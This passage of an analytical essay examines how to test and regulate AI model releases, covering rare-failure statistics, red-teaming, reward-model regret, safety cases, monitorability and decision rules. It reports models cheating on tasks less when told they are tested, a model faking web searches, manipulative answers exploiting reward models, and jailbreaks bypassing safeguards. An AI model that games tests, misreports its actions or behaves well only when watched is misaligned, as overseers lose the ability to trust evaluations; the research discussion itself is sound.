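A tester who has other reasons to trust the system can sometimes manage with fewer trials. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed a method known as conservative Bayesian inference, in which the tester states one belief instead of a full set of probabilities. Suppose the tester is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10 million, and wants 95% confidence that it is at most one in a million. The method assumes the least favourable probabilities that fit the stated belief. Here, they put 90% on a rate of exactly one in 10 million and 10% on a rate just above one in a million. After n clean trials, the odds in favour of the lower rate are

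9 × e^(0.0000009n)

The tester needs about 830,000 trials, instead of three million, to reach odds of 19 to 1. But a tester who starts with 50% confidence needs about 3.3 million, so the method saves no trials. The saving comes almost entirely from the initial belief. A strict development process can support that belief for aircraft software, but nobody has an equally good basis for a similar belief about a large language model.

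### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

A language model's answers are partly random, so a query that fails to produce a harmful answer once may produce one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

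Let p be the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query among n. In their experiments, p often grew with n so that −ln p shrank by about the same factor each time n grew tenfold. In this illustrative case, −ln p shrinks by a quarter each time, and only the first two rows of the table come from tests.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
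| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, a more dangerous error than forecasting too high.

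A factor of ten is good for a forecast of something the tester has never seen, but it is a wide margin for a legal limit. The method fits its curve to just the ten highest probabilities, so one unusual query can change the forecast. The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue to billions of queries but could not check this. Most importantly, they assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, which is false when attackers adapt to the model.

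Estimating each elicitation probability can take thousands of samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, sample answers from that version, and weight the answers to correct for the alteration. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original counts as one-thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

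The experiments on small open models show that testing only one answer per query can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. One model looked safer than another at first but worse after 1,000 samples per request. Harmless-looking rewordings could also shift a query's probability of getting a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

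This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studies the same problem for models that testers can only query.

OpenAI has compared its forecasts of model misbehaviour with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted misbehaviour in 20 categories, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. Across several GPT-5-series releases, the forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

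The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they expect to fix. Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly for behaviours that became much more or less common, which matter most to a release decision.

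This study is the best evidence so far that a developer can test a limit on expected harm, at least for common and mild harms. Outsiders could do some of the testing too. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's private data. But the study was designed to detect new behaviours only above a rate of about 0.003%, the same limit the zero-failure rule gives for 100,000 conversations. At a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below that rate would still occur almost 30,000 times a day. To estimate expected harm, a developer also has to combine the count of bad replies with an estimate of the harm from each, which for catastrophic misuse still means asking experts.

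### What red-teaming proves

Let S be every case that could arise and T the cases that red-teamers try. Since T is part of S, the worst result in T cannot be worse than the worst in S:

max over T of L(a, s) ≤ max over S of L(a, s)

Red-teaming gives a lower bound on worst-case harm, because the worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure the testers find. More red-teaming can raise that bound, but it can't give an upper bound unless the testers cover every case. Even for the lower bound, testers need to check that the failure would do harm outside the test, because a model that agrees to explain how to make a weapon may give instructions that don't work.

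Tests of dangerous capabilities have the same limitation. The best performance testers get from a model is a lower bound on what it can do, and someone with better tools or more patience may get more. A developer that concludes a model lacks a capability is judging that its testers tried at least as hard as any attacker will.

Some researchers search for failures automatically, by optimising prompts or retraining the model until it misbehaves. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

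Red-teaming results are more useful as evidence of how much effort an attack takes. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still bypass every system's safeguards in some way. A regulator with an expected-harm limit could give credit for the extra hours, since fewer criminals would persist that long. A regulator with a worst-case limit could not, because one persistent attacker is enough to exceed the limit. That attacker may also publish the method, and everyone else would then need only minutes to use it.

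### Is verification impossible?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that five mathematical results make it impossible to guarantee the safety of highly capable AI built by machine learning, but its argument has several weaknesses. If the claim were right, a regulator might have no reason to set worst-case targets.

Yao's supposed paradox rules out only a guarantee that a learning system will never make a mistake. People use machine learning because they can't write down every rule, but, according to Yao, they could make it safe only with examples that cover every rule completely. Learning systems can be useful without complete examples. A spam filter works well on messages unlike any it has seen, though nobody can guarantee that it will never make a mistake.

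One of the five results is that checking a system's safety is coNP-complete, which makes it about as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every formula. But the result concerns the hardest cases, so a particular system may still be easy to check. Engineers regularly complete such no-solution proofs for real computer chips. A developer can also make checking easier by restricting what a system can do.

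Another result is that safe systems make up zero volume of the space of possible systems. But training doesn't pick systems at random, and an option with zero volume can still be chosen on purpose, just as someone can choose the number 0.5 from the interval from 0 to 1. Allowing a tolerance of 0.01 on either side of 0.5 raises the acceptable share of the interval from zero to 2%. Yao states that the impossibility results carry over to nonzero tolerances under general conditions, but this example shows that they can't do so for every property, so those conditions matter a lot.

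When the paper appeared in June 2025, its core theorems were still being checked by computer. It also assumes that a system is safe only if it is proven never to cause a catastrophe on any input. Most safety targets accept some risk, so even correct proofs would not show that those targets are unachievable. Yao is right that data on rare disasters are scarce, but the zero-failure rule already expresses this problem in numbers.

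### Low test error and high regret

An average over test data can also hide a large regret. Many companies train language models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's ratings to predict how good they would find an answer. They then optimise the language model for high predicted scores. Regret here is how far the true quality of the language model's answers falls short of the best it could have given.

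Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a low average error on test data does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except one manipulative answer, which it scores 1 although its true quality is 0. The best honest answer to the same question has a true quality of 0.9. If the manipulative answer makes up 0.1% of the test data, the reward model's average error is only 0.001. But a language model optimised against these scores will always give the manipulative answer, so its regret is 0.9. If that answer were ten times rarer in the data, the average error would fall to 0.0001, but the regret would still be 0.9.

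The same researchers prove that a sufficiently low error does guarantee low regret. In the simple case above, let e be the average error and q the rarest answer's share of the test data. The error on any single answer is at most e/q, since otherwise that answer alone would push the average above e. The model's choice can be overrated by at most this much, and the best answer underrated by at most this much, so

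Regret ≤ 2e/q

If q is 0.1%, guaranteeing that regret is at most 0.1 requires an average error of at most 0.00005. A language model can write so many different answers that q would be tiny and the guarantee worthless. Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems remain when developers take the common precaution of penalising the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether more accurate reward models lead to lower regret. They trained ten reward models on data with different numbers of wrong labels, then treated each in turn as the true standard for the others. More accurate reward models tended to produce lower regret, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when the language model picked the highest-scoring of several answers. The correlation fell to 0.61 when they trained the language model against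 the scores, and reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different regret.

This is regret about training, so it doesn't measure the regret of a release decision. But the reason for the gap also applies to release tests. An average over typical inputs gives little weight to rare errors, while training or an attacker can search for those errors and make them common.

### The outcome of the option not taken

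A developer sees only the outcome of the option it chooses. If it releases a model and a serious cyberattack follows, investigators can't observe whether the attacker would have succeeded without the model. Anyone calculating regret can therefore measure at most one of the two outcomes directly and has to estimate the other.

When harms are small and separate, experiments can measure part of the difference a new model makes. A developer can give the new model to a random half of its customers, leave the others with the old one, and compare how often each group gets bad medical advice. This doesn't work for a pandemic or a collapse of the power grid, because either would affect both groups. OpenAI's simulation gives a similar comparison before release by having both models answer the same message in the same conversation. It shows how each model replies, but not what the user would have done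 next.

A regulator could ask a developer to record its forecasts before a release and compare them with events afterwards. This would test only the forecasts for the option the developer chose. A developer that routinely exaggerated the benefits of release, or the harm from holding back, could still have an excellent record on the forecasts that could be checked.

### When a model recognises the test

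All these methods assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. In the OpenAI study, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read records of the model's behaviour and judged whether each came from a test. It classified 99–100% of the records from standard evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of those from real use and about 5% of those from simulated conversations. That similarity is a strong argument for testing with simulated conversations.

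Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions when they came across warnings or restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use, so tests of this sort can overstate the danger. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved the results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong.

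Newer models may respond more to being told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

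If the pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for comparisons between models. The newer model seems to cheat 46 percentage points less than the older one with the line, but the difference is 23 points without it. Comparing models partly cancels the biases they share, but not when the new model is better than the old one at recognising tests.

The effect on the zero-failure rule can be much larger. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the others provide any evidence, so the number of clean trials required becomes

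n ≈ 3 ÷ [p × (1 − r)]

If r is 99%, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes 300 million trials instead of three million. If r is 100%, no number of trials is enough. A worst-case limit is hard to test because testers cannot trigger the failure in a model that misbehaves only when it is sure the situation is real.

### Combining evidence in a safety case

No single test is conclusive, so a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the main arguments. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards would stop the model from causing one, or that the model can be trusted not to try. For future systems, it might also defer to the judgement of other AI systems that it has good reason to trust. The inability argument is the simplest, but it becomes unavailable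 as models improve. A developer must then rely more on its safeguards, including monitoring.

Monitoring is getting harder, though. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular system. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, but expects that reading models' written reasoning will become a less reliable way to monitor them as they grow more intelligent. A safety case that was sound for one model may therefore fail for its successor even if the safeguards stay the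 same.

A safety case makes such dependencies visible, which is its main advantage over a list of test results. If a conclusion needs five claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. Two separate arguments for the same claim can reduce the doubt. If each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if both assume that the model isn't hiding its abilities, that chance could be close to 10%.

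There is also a limit to how low a risk any such argument can establish. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an estimate of a tiny risk must allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong:

Risk = P(argument sound) × risk if sound + P(argument unsound) × risk if unsound

Suppose a developer argues that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million. A reviewer thinks the argument is 95% likely to be sound, and would put the risk at one in 1,000 if it isn't. The reviewer's overall estimate is then about 51 in a million. Even if further testing reduced the developer's figure to zero, the reviewer's estimate would fall only to 50 in a million. Finding and fixing flaws in the argument would lower the estimate far more, and an outside checker can start that work before the release.

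## How would each target judge the same release?

In this illustrative example, a developer can fully release a new model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back for a year. Let θ be the chance that full release would cause a catastrophe during that year. Nobody knows θ, but the developer and its regulator agree that it lies between 0.00001 and 0.01. A catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. The restrictions remove nine-tenths of the danger but also 6 units of benefit. Holding the model back loses 20 units of benefit and does no harm.

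| Option | Expected loss for a given θ | Worst-case loss over the range | Maximum regret | Largest expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10,000θ | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| Restricted release | 6 + 1,000θ | **16** | **5.9** | 10 |
| Holding back | 20 | 20 | 19.9 | **0** |

Each value of θ counts as a state of the world here, so the worst case is the highest θ, not the catastrophe itself. If the states were "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the worst-case losses would be 10,000, 10,006 and 20, and holding back would be the best option under the worst-case rule however small θ was.

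Developers move between these options. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic first limited a model of this class to a handful of organisations because it thought existing safeguards were insufficient. Less than three months later, it released a public version with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* carries notices that the company suspended access to both models and later restored it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can therefore revise its choice when its estimate of θ changes.

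### Expected loss and the average of θ

Each option's loss is a straight line in θ, so a reviewer who minimises expected loss needs only the average of θ. Full release is better than restricted release if

10,000θ < 6 + 1,000θ, which means θ < 6/9,000 = 1/1,500

Restricted release is then best until the average reaches 0.014, where its loss equals the 20 units from holding back.

A small change of opinion can move a reviewer across the first of these thresholds. Suppose the reviewer thinks θ is probably 0.0001 but gives 5% weight to 0.01. The average θ is then about 0.0006, and full release has the lower expected loss, at 5.95 against 6.6 for restricted release. At 6% weight, the average θ is about 0.0007, and restricted release has the lower expected loss, at 6.7 against 6.9. These expected losses are so close that the wrong choice adds little loss on average. However, if θ really is 0.01,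 full release has an expected loss of 100 and restricted release only 16.

Testing is unlikely to settle the matter. By the zero-failure rule, showing that θ is below 1/1,500 takes about 4,500 independent trials without a catastrophe, each equivalent to a year of public use. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). To fit 4,500 years of use into thirty days, evaluators would have to run about 55,000 copies of the whole deployment at once, with realistic attackers in every copy.

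### Raising the upper end of the range

Over the stated range, the worst-case rule and minimax regret both choose restricted release. Restricted release has its largest regret at the bottom of the range, where it loses about 6 units and full release loses only 0.1. Full release has its largest regret at the top, where it loses 100 units and restricted release loses 16.

The two rules disagree when the upper end of the range for θ is between 0.014 and about 0.034. Under the worst-case rule, holding back is better than restricted release once 6 + 1,000θ exceeds 20, which happens above θ = 0.014. Holding back is then the best option at the top of the range, so restricted release has a regret there of 1,000θ − 14. Minimax regret still favors restricted release until θ reaches about 0.034, where that regret exceeds the 19.9 units of regret from holding back a model that turns out to be safe.

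| Upper end of the range | Lowest worst-case loss | Lowest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Full release | Full release |
| 0.001 | Restricted release | Full release |
| 0.01 | Restricted release | Restricted release |
| 0.02 | Holding back | Restricted release |
| 0.04 | Holding back | Holding back |

Minimax regret is the more permissive rule in both rows where the two rules differ. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the figure of 20 units for forgone benefit, because that figure is why minimax regret still selects restricted release when the upper end is 0.02.

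Neither rule responds to anything in the middle of the range. British electricity planners have faced the same problem. Their 2015 report considered 19 scenarios and used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* shows that the two most extreme scenarios determined the recommendation, 47.8 gigawatts. The planners could have changed any of the other 17 without affecting it, so long as none became more extreme than those two. In 2021, a government-appointed panel of experts was still worried about how much depended on the extreme scenarios.

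For the AI developer, the upper end is an assumption. Even confirming the original figure of 0.01 by testing alone would take about 300 catastrophe-free years of use. Dominitz and Manski cite Manski's law of decreasing credibility, under which conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger. An upper end of 0.001 is a much stronger assumption than 0.04, and a developer hoping for a full release would like to make it.

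### Capping harm first

A regulator could combine two of the targets. It would first cap the largest expected harm over the range, for example at 12 units, counting only harm. The developer would then choose, from the options that pass, the one with the lowest maximum regret, which also counts forgone benefit. The two steps match a distinction Ziosi and colleagues draw between criteria for accepting a risk and criteria for choosing between courses of action such as deployment, delay and restriction.

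With the original range, full release fails the cap because its expected harm could be 100. Restricted release, at 10, and holding back, at 0, both pass. The developer chooses restricted release because it has the lower maximum regret of the two. Restricted release still passes if the upper end of the range rises to 0.012, but fails above that.

Hodges and Lehmann (1952) proposed a similar combination in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*. They suggested keeping only the procedures whose maximum risk is within a given amount of the lowest achievable maximum, then choosing among them by average risk under guessed probabilities. At least one procedure always meets this limit because it is set relative to the best achievable. But unlike a fixed cap on harm, the limit loosens when every option is dangerous.

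The argument for capping harm first is that a rule can have low regret and still lead to terrible outcomes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that decides how an AI lab should divide its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. The regulator first limits the services that customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. Within those limits, it compares each rule's probability of catastrophe with that of the informed choice, the rule it would have chosen had it known how safety research works. It picks the rule whose largest excess over the informed choice is smallest. Gan considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works. In the ten where it does not also speed up capability research, the chosen rule's probability of catastrophe is within 0.15 percentage points of the informed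 choice's. Yet if the danger continues after the lab has finished its most capable model, the same rule leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe. These results describe an assumed scenario and are not forecasts, but they show why a regulator would not want to limit only lost services and delays and leave the harm to a regret rule.

In the worked release, the cap almost entirely determines the decision. Full release passes only while the upper end is at most 0.0012, and whenever it passes, it also has the lowest maximum regret. When only restricted release and holding back pass, restricted release has the lower loss at every possible θ, so any sensible rule would choose it. Minimax regret therefore amounts here to choosing the least restrictive option that passes the cap. The choice between passing options is harder only with other caps.

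A cap of 12 can also force a choice that is worse in every state, which decision theorists agree in rejecting. If the upper end is 0.013, restricted release could do 13 units of expected harm, so it fails the target. The developer must then hold back and lose 20 units, although restricted release would lose at most 19. A regulator might accept this on the ground that benefits to customers cannot justify deaths among other people. Otherwise, it should raise the cap to 14, the benefit that restricted release preserves compared with holding back.

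### Who could check the two steps, and how a developer could game them

| Input | Where it matters | Who could check it | How a developer could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of θ | Both steps | Outside evaluators with access to the model and company data | Report a lower figure |
| Effect of the restrictions | Both steps | Red-teamers and auditors | Test them only under favourable conditions |
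| Size of the cap and what it covers | First step | The regulator, which sets it | Split one release into several |
| Forgone benefits | Second step | A regulator with data on customers and alternatives | Exaggerate them |
| List of options | Second step | The regulator | Add or omit options |

The upper end of θ is the figure a developer would be most tempted to understate. If an honest estimate were 0.013, a developer could get a restricted release approved by reporting 0.012, and no observation would contradict it. Banks that use their own risk models face a similar temptation. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used data on individual loans in Germany and found that banks systematically underreported risk, more so where they had more to gain. An earlier version of the study found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual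 default rates. Researchers could detect this because loans default often enough to compare estimates with outcomes. An AI developer's estimate of a rare catastrophe could be too low by a factor of ten for many years before anyone had comparable evidence.

Somebody other than the developer should therefore set the upper end, or at least have the power to raise it. Some of the institutions for this are beginning to appear. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. According to Gan, independent auditors assess the companies' internal controls under the accord, and a board committee oversees the results. Auditors could check whether the restrictions are switched on for every user, which matters because Anthropic's weapons filters once left out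 its contractors for almost a year. They would find it much harder to judge whether θ could be 0.012 or 0.02. The US review before release may also not cover every developer. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that companies working with open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit them.

An easier way to get around the cap is to split the release. Suppose the upper end is 0.002, so a full release could do 20 units of expected harm. If the developer launches the model as two products, each with half the users and half the danger, each could do 10 units and both would pass. The regulator can prevent this by applying the cap to everything a developer has in use, but then it has to add up risks across models.

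The cap makes exaggerated benefits less of a threat. Under minimax regret alone, a developer that overstated both forgone benefits by a factor of about 7.5 could make full release the recommended choice for the original range. Overstating benefits cannot make full release meet the cap under the two-step target, because the first step ignores benefits.

The list of options matters more. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) points out that the options used to calculate regret need not be the ones the chooser may pick, so the regulator has to say which list applies. Suppose the cap is 15 and the upper end is 0.0015. All three options pass, and restricted release has the lowest maximum regret, 5.9 against 7.5 for full release. The developer then proposes a fourth option, release without safeguards, which adds 2 units of benefit and doubles the danger. It fails the cap with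 30 units of expected harm. But if it still counts towards regret, the maximum regret of restricted release rises to 7.8, and full release becomes the choice.

Leaving failed options out of the calculation prevents this manoeuvre, but not one that uses an option that passes. It can also make the target stricter. With a cap of 30 and an upper end of 0.03, restricted release has a maximum regret of 16. Holding back has a maximum regret of 19.9 if full release counts as an alternative, so the developer would choose restricted release. If full release does not count, the figure for holding back falls to 14, and the developer would hold back. I would count only the options that pass, because a regulator should not treat the benefits of a forbidden release as something the developer gave up.

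### Comparison with aviation's paired rules

Aviation rules ban catastrophic single failures and cap the probability of each failure condition. An aircraft must meet both limits. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a calculation alone generally cannot show that a failure condition is improbable enough.

Unlike the single-failure rule, the two-step AI target depends on the probabilities, because both steps use the same upper end of the range for θ. If the true figure is 0.05 but everyone believes it is 0.01, restricted release passes the cap and has the lowest regret, even though its expected harm is actually 50.

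A closer copy of the aviation pair would add a rule that no single safeguard's failure may open the way to a catastrophe. The worked release would probably not meet it if its restrictions depended on one filter. Even the cap leaves little room for such a failure. With the original range, suppose there is a probability f that the restrictions fail completely. The largest expected harm is then

(1 − f) × 10 + f × 100 = 10 + 90f

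This stays within 12 only if f is below about 2.2%.

Aviation's pair of requirements has its own weak point in the decision about what counts as catastrophic, as the 737 MAX showed. Boeing classed a malfunction of the automatic nose-down system as "major", a class below catastrophic, according to Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019). The FAA's current guidance allows a major failure to be about 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one, and the ban on catastrophic single failures does not cover it. An AI developer could likewise decide, by mistake or to its own advantage, that some route to disaster does not belong in θ.
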